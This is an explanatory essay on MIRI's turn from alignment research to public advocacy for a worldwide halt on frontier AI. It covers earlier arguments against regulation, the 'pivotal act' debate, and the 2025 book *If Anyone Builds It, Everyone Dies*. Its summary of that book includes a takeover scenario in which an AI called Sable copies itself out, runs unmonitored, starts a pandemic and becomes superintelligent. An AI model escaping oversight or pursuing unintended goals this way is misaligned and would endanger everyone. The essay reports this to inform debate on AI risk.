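# MIRI's turn to public advocacy, and how AI safety groups judge their earlier political restraint

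## Why AI safety groups stayed out of politics before 2023

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and one of the oldest organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For most of its history it worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. It particularly fears superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans at every strategically relevant task. In 2023 MIRI shifted its main effort to advocacy aimed at the public, officials and companies. It now asks governments for an internationally enforced halt to the development of more capable frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems.

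Other researchers, campaigners and funders have since reassessed their own earlier caution and disagree about how much of it was a mistake. The disputed choices date from roughly 2000 to 2022, and several of the people who made them wrote down their reasons at the time.

### MIRI's first two decades

Eliezer Yudkowsky, together with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's own timeline, the original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky soon dropped that assumption, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. Burden et al. (2023), in their history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, could not determine when the institute stopped trying to hurry AI along.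 Its first arguments against regulation come from the years when it already worried about what goals an AI would have but still hoped to see one soon.

From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly built a community. Yudkowsky's posts on reasoning, decision theory and AI led to the group blog LessWrong, and the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. About 600 people attended the second summit, according to Bailey (2007) in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*. In 2013 the institute took its present name and concentrated on foundational mathematics, running workshops to attract outside researchers. In 2017 it added a more engineering-heavy programme, which its leaders had largely given up on by the end of 2020.

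Throughout this period, MIRI aimed its outreach at people who might do technical work. In the transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (Open Philanthropy, 2013), Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, defended their plans to three sceptics: Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in effective philanthropy, and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change, so the mission was to "just go do it". He wanted a community that did research, and had little interest in one that would be "influential on someone else". Muehlhauser argued that nobody else would make the technical progress, that universities took technical papers more seriously than strategic ones, and that other groups had taken over the strategy research and community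 building that MIRI had once done.

### Three kinds of restraint

Later writers regret different kinds of political restraint, of which there are three. A group may decline to ask for laws, it may talk only to specialists, or it may speak publicly but understate the outcome it fears, writing of "harms" when its members privately expect extinction.

MIRI did not ask for laws or seek a mass audience, but it barely softened its claims about the risk. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a broad range of AI designs might look safe at first and then "cause human extinction". In other groups, people who opposed early legislation usually said so at the time and gave reasons, but those who chose milder wording seldom mentioned that choice in the same document. The evidence for softening therefore comes mostly from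 later recollection.

### Why not ask for laws?

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length design for an AI with benevolent goals, gives the earliest full explanation for staying out of politics. ("Friendly AI" was the institute's phrase before "alignment" came into use.) He argued that legislators would adopt whichever rules sounded most plausible, and that at the time these were all variations on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which place unbreakable restraints on a machine presumed hostile. Yudkowsky thought this approach was hopeless because once an AI stops wanting to be friendly, its makers have already lost.

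Even if the rules were better, no court could check whether people had complied with them. He compared such rules to a law requiring programmers to write modular code. A programmer who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. He preferred to rely on the brightest researchers, who he supposed would run the most advanced projects, and on informal pressure from people able to judge their work.

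Yudkowsky was harsher about a ban. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had proposed in 2000 that humanity relinquish certain dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky replied that no "we" existed that could do it. He argued that even if the United States and most other countries outlawed AI, computing power would keep getting cheaper, and AI would come within reach of non-compliant states, then of factions, then of "a lone hacker in a basement". He thought a ban would also drive projects out of public view and give the lead to people who cared less about safety. He said that anyone who believed the world could give up advancing computer technology should first get it to give up nuclear weapons, as a test case.

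The case for staying out of politics depended heavily on the idea that a hacker in a basement could build AI. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues still suspected that AI was mainly a software problem awaiting new insight, and if that were true, a government would have had almost nothing to inspect. Frontier AI turned out to need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. An early critic, Hibbard (2003), had predicted in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that the most powerful systems would run on $5 billion computers belonging to wealthy organisations. He expected those organisations to give the systems their own values, with companies pursuing profit and governments pursuing political and military strength. He argued that only pressure for regulation from a broad popular movement could force them to serve everyone else, and he wanted an agency to monitor development. He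 also accused the institute of contempt for the democratic process. The institute heard his argument for regulation and rejected it.

Yudkowsky later put his objection in more general terms in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford collection on global catastrophes. The chapter sorts strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs one sufficiently talented and well-funded team. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as a legislature or the world's governments, and a unanimous strategy fails if anyone defects. Yudkowsky thought that slowing a technology down was majoritarian and difficult, and that halting it tended to require unanimity, which was impossible. He thought raising a hundred million dollars for a research team was also hard, but vastly easier than global political change.

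The chapter did allow that laws that got most developers to behave might be enough if AI improved gradually and no single careless developer could wreck the world. Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps in capability were more likely, in which case the outcome would depend on whether whoever built the first very powerful AI made it safe. This expectation also made him pessimistic about governments. In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, he said he would be much more optimistic about civilisation's response if he foresaw a series of AI disasters of slowly increasing size, which he did not.

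By 2010 the institute was also arguing that the benefits of AI, and the competitive edge it gives, would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. Yudkowsky and colleagues listed international cooperation and avoiding an arms race among topics that deserved research, but campaigning for a treaty was not part of the plan. Wikipedia's article *Friendly artificial intelligence*, in a version archived in 2013, described MIRI as an organisation that "generally aims to avoid government involvement".

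Researchers in Oxford reached a similar position for different reasons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005. Carrick Flynn, who ran its AI strategy programme, reported in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) a "wide consensus" in the community that, a few robust recommendations aside, nobody should propose concrete policy prematurely. He thought that governments could be useful, but that the community did not yet know whether to ask them for a national AI laboratory, strict liability for accidents or more public money for research. A wrong choice could be hard to undo, because it is "much easier to start an arms race than to stop it" and difficult to pass a law that reverses one you have just lobbied for.

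He advised gaining skills and positions of influence, especially in the US federal government, and being ready to act once research had clarified the direction. He also warned that the window for a large mobilisation might be very narrow, which conflicts somewhat with his advice, since a movement that waits for clarity can miss it. Readers objected within weeks that officials would make AI policy anyway, but with less thought. The essay is now labelled "No longer endorsed".

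### Fear of publicity

A group can keep away from legislators and still talk to the public. The early texts give separate reasons for not doing that either.

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) treats public attention as dangerous whether people approve of AI or disapprove. Approval would speed AI up, though he counted this partly as a benefit because he wanted AI to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. Disapproval would most probably take the form of a panic about technology, which would produce unworkable laws and discredit research on safe AI along with everything else. He conceded that a campaign which stuck to realistic dangers would do less damage, but thought it "spectacularly unlikely" that such a campaign would ever exist.

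Fifteen years later, the worry was coming from the institute's potential funders. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, made AI risk a priority in 2016. Karnofsky announced this in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he warned that it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good. Attempts to publicize the risks could lead to crude or inaccurate press coverage, and he believed they already had to some degree. Such coverage could then prompt premature or counterproductive regulation. He wanted leading machine-learning researchers to work on the problem, but noted that their field gave them little incentive to do so.

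Karnofsky's caution was consistent with his estimates. He put the chance of "transformative" AI, comparable in effect to the industrial revolution, at 10% or more within twenty years. His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely, partly because he expected people to take precautions. On those estimates, there was time to build a field quietly. MIRI's leaders were far more pessimistic about the outcome, so they needed a different justification for their silence, which was the hope that a technical solution would make politics unnecessary.

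### The pivotal act

Even if one laboratory solves the technical problem, a careless laboratory can still build a dangerous AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* compares this risk to turning over cards from a deck. If every new AI gets its own territory, most of them may be benevolent, but sooner or later one will be the ace of spades, an aggressor that devours everyone without an impregnable defence. Yudkowsky therefore thought the first Friendly AI would probably become a kind of operating system for the whole solar system, unobtrusive but able to intervene.

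In later discussions this idea took a more modest form, the "pivotal act", a single action large enough to turn the world off a dangerous path. Usually the term means that the first team with an aligned AI uses it to shut down all the dangerous projects. This is an alternative to politics because nobody has to persuade a government.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued against the plan in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He had met at least a dozen people who sincerely supported the plan. They reasoned that advanced AI could cause extinction unless its makers align it very carefully, and that if the first group to succeed leaves other projects running, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. They concluded that the first group should use its AI to destroy its competitors' hardware. Critch accepted both premises but denied that the conclusion followed. He argued that long before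 a company had such an AI, it would have other startling capabilities that it could demonstrate to neutral and influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology.

Critch also argued that planning such an act would do harm years before it happened. A company that plans to disable its rivals by force gives them reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they race harder. It also has to hire people who can tolerate an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world, and Critch expected them to trust one another less as the team grew and to act rashly once they had power. He did not object to humanity developing ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, only to AI companies planning it. A follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposed spreading the work over many people and institutions, which would require more coordination but reduce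 extreme risks.

Defenders of pivotal acts were not persuaded. The LessWrong discussion *Pivotal acts means something specific* included the argument that AI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without some major deliberate action. Yudkowsky added that effective acts lay outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without others dismissing them as absurd. A commenter on Critch's follow-up suggested, fairly it seems, that perhaps neither man could name a strategy that would work and stay entirely inside the window. Critch was betting that evidence would persuade outsiders, and in early 2022 there was little experience to show whether he was right.

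### What charity law allows

MIRI is a 501(c)(3) organisation, a type of US charity whose donors can deduct their gifts. The law forbids these charities from supporting or opposing candidates for office, but it allows them to lobby as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of their work.

Since "substantial" is vague, a charity can choose a spending test instead. Its yearly lobbying limit is then 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget for charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000, and 5% of the remainder, with an overall ceiling of $1 million. At most a quarter of this limit may be spent urging the public to press legislators. A charity with a $6 million budget could therefore spend $450,000 on lobbying, including up to $112,500 on public appeals.

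Lobbying in this sense means trying to influence specific legislation. It does not include telling the public that superintelligence would kill everyone, or publishing a study of how a treaty might work. The rules give a charity good reason to leave particular bills to a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4), which can lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. They cannot explain why a charity would avoid speaking to the public or choose milder words.

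### Exceptions

Not every AI safety group stayed out of public advocacy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, published open letters from 2015, including one that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Its best-funded early work was still research. Coefficient Giving's overview for donors, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, records a $10 million gift from Elon Musk for the institute to pass on to researchers. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) was also widely read, and Musk and Bill Gates praised it.

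Universities took up AI policy as a subject of study. Brookings' contributor page for Carrick Flynn lists him at two of the new centres, the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), which began as a 2016 draft, described what would be distinctive about a world on the verge of superintelligence and used this to identify considerations that long-term AI policy should weigh more heavily. It offered criteria for judging policies rather than draft legislation. Even contact with officials was still in dispute, and a 2018 session on *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy* debated whether people in the field should actively engage with the national security and defence parts of the US government at all.

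## Why MIRI changed course

MIRI's technical plan failed before its leaders had a political plan to replace it. They admitted the failure in December 2020 but did not turn to politics until 2023. MIRI announced the change in January 2024.

### The research push fails

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the research he and Yudkowsky had pursued since 2017 had "largely failed", in the sense that neither of them had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They had been looking for a new way to build AI that people could align. They wanted an alternative to the usual method of machine learning, in which a training process automatically adjusts a huge number of settings and nobody is sure how the finished system works. Soares could not tell whether they had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard or the theory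 was flawed. But he thought the work was going too slowly, given how soon someone might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

His verdict covered one research programme. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most other alignment proposals, but they responded by looking for better research. They considered hosting a wider range of approaches, committing to a new one after a period of exploration, or reusing ideas from the 2017 work. They did not mention policy or public campaigning. Lack of money does not explain the omission, since MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year and had enough support to skip its winter fundraiser.

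In September 2021, Yudkowsky still thought politics was hopeless. He said in a discussion that he had written fiction about a world coordinated enough to shut down its computing industry, but that Earth would never do so. "Relative to remotely plausible levels of future coordination," he said, "we have a technical problem."

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay on LessWrong arguing that humanity would not solve the AI alignment problem, or even try very hard. He thought survival was out of reach and proposed that people instead try to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity". He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. On that scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as raising it from 10% to 18%, so people could still see a point in work that barely improved the outlook.

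In the essay, Yudkowsky saw no hope in politics either. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he wrote, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. One reader thought a serious policy effort had a better than even chance of success. Yudkowsky suggested first trying to win a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, as an easier test. In 2001 he had proposed a similar test, involving nuclear weapons, to people who believed in relinquishing technology.

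He had changed his mind about speaking plainly, though. He wrote that he had tried for a while to live "by the dictum of not panicking people", and that it hadn't particularly worked. Since panic could no longer disrupt any plans, he thought people should talk about the danger openly. So MIRI began speaking more candidly out of despair, almost a year before its leaders saw signs that the public might respond well.

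The date left some readers unsure whether he was serious. A colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's endorsement, that the title and the last answer were jokes but the pessimism was real, and that MIRI had not given up. Estimates of the risk varied within MIRI, from 66% to 98% among the five researchers there who replied to a survey the colleague had run a year earlier.

### The surprises of 2023

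OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Between the two releases, Yudkowsky gave an interview to Bankless, a podcast mostly about cryptocurrency. MIRI described the interview on its blog as a "very frank overview" of his views.

On 29 March 2023, TIME magazine published Yudkowsky's response to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this was better than nothing but did not sign, because he believed the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted states to track all sales of GPUs, the chips used to train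 AI, and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought a halt was impossible because every country would have to agree. Under his 2023 proposal, not every country would have to, because those that agreed would use force against one that didn't. The proposal also assumes that dangerous AI needs large clusters of chips, which states can find, and can't be built in a hacker's basement. He still didn't expect governments to adopt it, and wrote that he and his partner would call it a miracle if they did.

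But friends had told Yudkowsky that when people outside the industry first heard about the risk of extinction, they said "maybe we should not build AGI, then." This gave him a "tiny flash of hope", because he thought it was saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of trying to get the industry to take the problem seriously.

In October 2023 MIRI announced that Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, would succeed Soares as chief executive. Bourgon explained the new priorities in January, in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI (2024) gave three reasons for them:

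- GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 were more impressive than some of the staff had expected. It now seemed more plausible that someone could build a world-destroying AI with few new ideas, or none.
- The public and policymakers were more receptive to arguments about extinction than MIRI had expected. Bourgon cited the reception of the Bankless interview and the TIME article.
- AI scientists were taking the risk more seriously. Bourgon thought public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, were pivotal. So was a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed.

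He also described attending a US Senate forum. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", slang for someone's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, while senators and their staff took notes. Bourgon wrote that nobody at MIRI would have predicted this at the start of the year. The forum took place in December with sixteen guests (Stewart, 2024, *April 2024 Newsletter*). MIRI's change of strategy was well under way by then, so the forum cannot have prompted it. Gretta Duleba, who manages MIRI's communications, had joined around May.

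All this showed attention and goodwill, but none of it showed a government moving towards a halt. The TIME article was the most viewed page on the magazine's site for a week, but that figure includes readers who thought Yudkowsky was wrong. It is also weak evidence of MIRI's own influence, since ChatGPT, Hinton and Bengio would probably have changed the conversation without MIRI. Still, MIRI had expected very little from the public, so even modest interest was a good reason to raise its estimate.

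### The ranking argument

Bourgon argued that humanity may well build smarter-than-human AI soon, that the alignment field is very unlikely to be ready, and that governments could prevent a catastrophe by agreeing to halt development. Until recently, MIRI had "much more hope" in a technical solution, despite little progress, because the obstacles to such an agreement seemed so obvious. By the end of 2023, it had become less hopeful about a technical solution and more hopeful about an agreement, which it now considered more likely to work. MIRI still described policy efforts as "very unlikely to save us".

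The argument is therefore about which plan is least bad, and it would hold even if MIRI's opinion of politics had barely improved. In a later exchange on LessWrong, Yudkowsky wrote that he was no great optimist about policy but that "There is just nothing else left."

Much depends on how soon AGI arrives. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was nine years. The mean was higher, at 14.6 years, partly because one researcher said 52.

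Soares and Yudkowsky also wanted a very long halt, because they thought humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for example by copying human minds into computers, and to leave alignment to the smarter people who would result. If they are right, giving today's researchers a few more years would achieve little, and the political task is much larger than securing a short halt.

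Several readers of the mission update disputed the premise that alignment was out of reach. One guessed that only ten or twenty people had ever tried original approaches, and that many of them shared similar assumptions. The reader noted that physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought carried light, before Einstein made progress by doing without it. Years of little progress on alignment might likewise mean researchers had the wrong concepts, in which case the next advance could be sudden.

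Another critic had thought in 2011 that MIRI was overconfident about solving alignment quickly, and now thought it was probably overconfident that the problem was so hard. The critic worried that a large public campaign based on a mistaken estimate could discredit everyone who wanted a pause. Someone who appears to work at MIRI replied that the premise that alignment is so hard did matter, and that without it they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

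The critic put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about 50%, and thought this was more than enough to justify something like a pause. That seems right, and it suggests that justifying a halt doesn't require as much pessimism as MIRI has. But a 50% risk does not by itself give alignment researchers a reason to put politics ahead of their research, so MIRI needed its greater pessimism mainly to justify how it used its own staff and money.

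### Was the earlier choice wrong?

If politics was the better bet in 2023, it may seem that MIRI should have chosen it earlier. That doesn't follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2023 alignment research had a 2% chance of averting catastrophe and a halt had a 4% chance. Those figures are compatible with very different situations in 2017:

| Invented history | Alignment in 2017 | Halt in 2017 | Better bet in 2017 |
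|---|---|---|---|
| The public became receptive only after ChatGPT | 10% | 1% | Research |
| The public was always receptive, and alignment once looked feasible | 10% | 4% | Research |
| The public was always receptive, and alignment was never likely | 2% | 4% | Politics |

Evidence that the public turned out to be reasonable is not enough to show that MIRI's earlier strategy was a mistake. If people became receptive only after using ChatGPT, MIRI was right about politics in 2017. If they had been receptive all along, MIRI underestimated them, but research was still the better bet as long as alignment had a 10% chance of being solved. Research was the worse bet only if a halt was already more likely than a technical solution, and even then MIRI's choice might have been sensible given the evidence it had.

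However, these numbers assume an all-or-nothing choice, which favors MIRI. It could have kept most of its staff on research and spent a small part of its budget on finding out how the public would react. The evidence that changed its leaders' minds came largely from a podcast interview and a magazine article, both inexpensive. Readers might have ignored an article in 2017, since few had used an impressive AI system, but their indifference would at least have given MIRI some evidence for its low estimate.

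### Was MIRI the right group to do it?

Even if a halt is more likely to succeed than alignment research, MIRI might do more good by staying with research, because the choice depends on how much its own work adds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a year of MIRI's effort would raise the chance of solving alignment by 0.05 percentage points, but the chance of a halt by only 0.02 points because other groups are better at politics. MIRI should then keep doing research, even if a halt is twice as likely to succeed overall.

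A senior member of MIRI's staff made a version of this objection in a note to the mission update. The note gives her name only as "Lisa", but Bourgon thanks Lisa Thiergart for her comments on the draft, and Stewart names her as the manager of MIRI's research programme. Thiergart dissented from "this overall choice", though she agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for regulation. She thought research was MIRI's "greater comparative advantage" in the medium to long term, and she wanted MIRI to hire more people for empirical research.

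She thought strong technical arguments aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies were needed more than public messages built on philosophical arguments. She expected to achieve more by influencing those companies and building a scientific consensus than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. She also wanted MIRI to help research how regulators could use measurements of AI systems in safety standards, partly so that AI companies would not be the only ones producing this knowledge.

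MIRI's record gives her argument mixed support. Its main research effort had recently failed by its own leaders' account, so research was not obviously what it did best. But it had even less experience of politics. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how confident MIRI was that a foundational research group could make a difference there, and another noted that it had probably recruited its staff for quite different skills. MIRI's charitable status also limits how much it can lobby, as Bourgon acknowledged. Its best evidence of an advantage was the attention Yudkowsky had attracted. His TIME article drew readers and prompted questions at a White House press briefing, which very few alignment researchers could have managed.

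MIRI eventually adopted part of Thiergart's plan. By April 2024 it was setting up a team for technical governance, meaning research on how to monitor and enforce rules for AI. Thiergart and Peter Barnett were the first members, and MIRI hoped the team would have five to eight people by the end of the year. The team planned to examine weaknesses in AI companies' safety policies, respond to consultations from the US standards agency NIST, the European Union and the United Nations, and advise policymakers.

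MIRI cut back its alignment research to make room for public advocacy. In a reply to Roko (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member of MIRI's communications team wrote that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". They added that the work of making this change was a large part of why MIRI had looked quieter from outside in 2024 than in 2023.

One commenter on the mission update thought the change would do more harm than good, because MIRI had demoralised young people who might have gone on to solve the problem. Another replied that people should do what they think will work, rather than keep up a hopeless plan to trick others into trying it. The second commenter seems right about honesty, but MIRI's pessimism could still do harm if it is mistaken.

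### The case for being blunt

In May 2024, Duleba explained in the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* how MIRI would address the public. MIRI's stated objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (MIRI, 2024). In January, Bourgon had written about bringing important ideas into the Overton window, but Duleba wrote that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the window rather than shift it.

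She mainly wanted to reach policymakers and their staff. Some of them can't judge the technical claims themselves, so she also wanted to reach their advisers, especially people with national security experience. She did not expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts, and did not think MIRI needed to. The general public mattered because elected politicians want to please voters. She also planned to keep talking to very technical people, partly because only they could hold MIRI's arguments to a high standard.

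Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic. They told her to stay well within the Overton window, build up credibility and avoid spending any of it on seeming weird. She rejected this advice for three reasons:

- Many other organisations already take the diplomatic approach, which leaves a gap for a group that speaks candidly.
- Audiences are tired of ordinary politics and know when someone is manipulating them.
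- Diplomatic language won't produce action as drastic as MIRI wants.

She thought the most important reason was probably the need for drastic action. Politicians usually pass laws by trading concessions, and she feared that this would make any law meant to prevent human extinction too weak to work. She thought they would pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

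This argument is persuasive only to someone who thinks weaker laws are nearly worthless. If modest rules reduce the risk somewhat, a politician who has never accepted the danger of extinction can still do some good, and diplomacy may be the best way to win their vote. Duleba's claim about tired audiences is plausible, but she gave no evidence for it.

Her point about the gap is stronger, because it could hold even if bluntness works less well than diplomacy on average. If a dozen groups are already being diplomatic, the first blunt one may add more than a thirteenth diplomatic one would. This assumes the blunt group doesn't damage the others' reputations, which was one of the things the critic of the mission update feared. Duleba accepted that in the short term people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it, but thought it would keep a reputation for honesty.

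MIRI also made a smaller request, asking governments and AI companies to prepare an "off switch" so that they could stop dangerous development if they later decided to. A politician could agree to this without first accepting that superintelligence would kill everyone, so MIRI's efforts did not depend entirely on persuading people of that.

### What MIRI chose to produce

Duleba divided MIRI's output into "rock" content, such as a website or a book, which should stay useful for years, and "wave" content, which responds to the news and appears mostly in the media and on social networks. She imagined someone hearing about the risk on a talk show, looking up MIRI's website or reading a book, and then following MIRI on social media, where regular reminders would keep the subject in mind.

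She thought MIRI had work to do almost everywhere but should probably start with rock content. MIRI was considering a new website for beginners, a detailed online reference and a short book for general readers. Its leaders published the book in 2025. The communications team was too small to do everything, and good candidates were hard to find because she wanted excellent writers who used only valid arguments and shared MIRI's outlook.

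She also listed three things that MIRI would not put effort into:

- **Protests and grassroots campaigning.** Duleba thought these did not suit MIRI's strengths and was glad that others were making progress with them. Some of the staff joined protests as individuals.
- **Demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities.** She supported other groups that showed early versions of dangerous abilities. But she thought that by the time anyone could demonstrate the most worrying ones, it would be too late. Critch had been more hopeful in 2022 that companies could demonstrate startling capabilities in time.
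- **Making Yudkowsky more famous.** MIRI already depended too heavily on his time and energy, and it wanted to find another spokesperson.

The decision about Yudkowsky was sensible, but it exposed a weakness in the case for the new strategy. Much of MIRI's evidence that it could reach the public came from his interview and article, so MIRI did not yet know how well it could reach people without him.

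### What MIRI conceded

MIRI's leaders readily admitted that they had not foreseen how reasonably the public would respond or how much interest senators would show. They also admitted that their main research effort had failed. Duleba added that MIRI was new to communications and policy and was very likely making some mistakes.

She also criticised past silence, writing that many people who knew about the risk had "largely kept silent about it over the years" or had talked only to other insiders. She asked them to start talking to their friends and families. She said that many people in other organisations agreed with MIRI in private but gave a "watered-down version" in public. She named no one and did not say whether the silence had extended to MIRI. Yudkowsky's passing remark in 2022 about trying not to panic people comes closer to an admission about MIRI's conduct, but he was describing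 his personal approach.

Neither Bourgon nor Duleba said that MIRI should have gone to the public or to governments sooner. Bourgon treated the old strategy as a reasonable choice that new evidence had overturned. He did not return to Yudkowsky's early arguments against regulation, or ask what a campaign might have achieved in 2015. He thought MIRI should "just ditch" any belief or strategy that turned out to be wrong. That attitude probably made it easier to change course, but it also gave MIRI little reason to work out when the old strategy had stopped making sense.

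## The 2025 book and MIRI's public campaign

The short book that MIRI was considering in May 2024 came out on 16 September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares stated their conclusion in the title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means a superintelligence made with anything like current techniques and understanding. They did not think any AI system of 2025 could kill everyone, and they spent little time predicting when a dangerous one would arrive.

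### The argument

Kraus (2025) sets out the book's reasoning step by step in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the law and national security site Lawfare. The argument begins with the feature of machine learning that Yudkowsky and Soares had tried to avoid in their own research. Training sets billions of numbers automatically, and nobody can work out from them how the AI will behave. The two therefore call modern AI "grown, not crafted". They compare its engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will affect its behaviour.

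In the second step, the authors argue that training an AI to succeed at difficult tasks also trains it to want things, but not necessarily what its makers intended. They say an AI "wants" something if it reliably acts to bring it about, whether or not it feels anything. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces and lays traps, so in this sense it wants to win. Evolution favoured organisms that survive and reproduce, and it produced humans who crave ice cream. Similarly, an AI that learned to be helpful in training might have strange goals that lead it to do something else once it has more power.

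The third step is that a superintelligence with such goals would defeat humanity. It could think much faster than people, copy itself in minutes and invent technology that nobody had foreseen. It wouldn't need to hate anyone to do this, because keeping people alive and flourishing is not the most efficient way to achieve most other goals. Three chapters tell the story of an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, runs it where nobody is watching and starts a pandemic. It later improves itself into a superintelligence and covers the Earth with power plants.

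This step assumes that AI will go far beyond human ability. *The Problem* (Bensinger and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject that MIRI staff wrote separately from the book, gives as one reason to expect this that computers usually end up much better than people at any task they learn to do. In the board game Go, for example, AI went from never having beaten the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year.

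The authors conclude that nobody should build superintelligence. If it would kill everyone no matter who built it, a country can't protect itself just by choosing not to build it, so the authors want an international agreement to monitor advanced chips and shut down the research. MIRI published a draft treaty along with the book.

The book argues that engineers can't rely on fixing problems as they appear, as they do with cars and aeroplanes, because they can learn from failures only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone. The methods they develop in that period must then work the first time on an AI that is strong enough to do so. The book compares this with launching a space probe, whose defects may show up only when it is too far away to repair.

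### Why the authors would not soften it

The book has a large online supplement. In one of its essays, Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, responds to people who think that anyone worried about superintelligence should talk about job losses, AI-assisted bioterrorism or the water that data centres use. He gives four reasons for rejecting this advice:

- It is dishonest, and people notice. Someone who argues for an issue they privately consider secondary tends to sound confused or evasive.
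- It is probably unnecessary, because officials respond better to a frank conversation.
- Measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism do little to stop superintelligence.
- There may be too little time to start with familiar issues and lead people gradually to the main one.

Duleba had already argued in 2024 that audiences notice manipulation. Soares drew on his conversations with elected officials since mid-2023. At one dinner, he said, people "concerned about AI" brought up terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of an AI that could improve itself and wipe out humanity, perhaps within three years. He also said that friends in policy had spent years warning about bioterrorism without achieving anything that would prevent superintelligence.

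The dinner story shows that some officials can take a blunt warning, but those who agree to dine with Soares may not be typical. His complaint about his friends is weaker, since MIRI's blunt approach hadn't achieved anything that would prevent superintelligence either. The accusation of dishonesty applies only to people who hide their main concern, not to those who talk about bioterrorism because they think it is the more urgent danger.

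Soares admitted that he and Yudkowsky had no expertise in politics. He wrote that the time for political games "has passed", which leaves open whether he thinks they once made sense. In the essay, he criticised what other people were still doing and did not discuss MIRI's own earlier decision to stay away from the public.

### Launch and endorsements

The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, according to a fundraising post by MIRI (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares gave interviews to Ezra Klein, Sam Harris, the YouTube educator Hank Green and others, and their appearances drew millions of views.

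People who agree on little else endorsed the book, including former Donald Trump strategist Steve Bannon, actor and television host Whoopi Goldberg, and liberal commentator Matt Yglesias. AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and several former national security officials also praised it.

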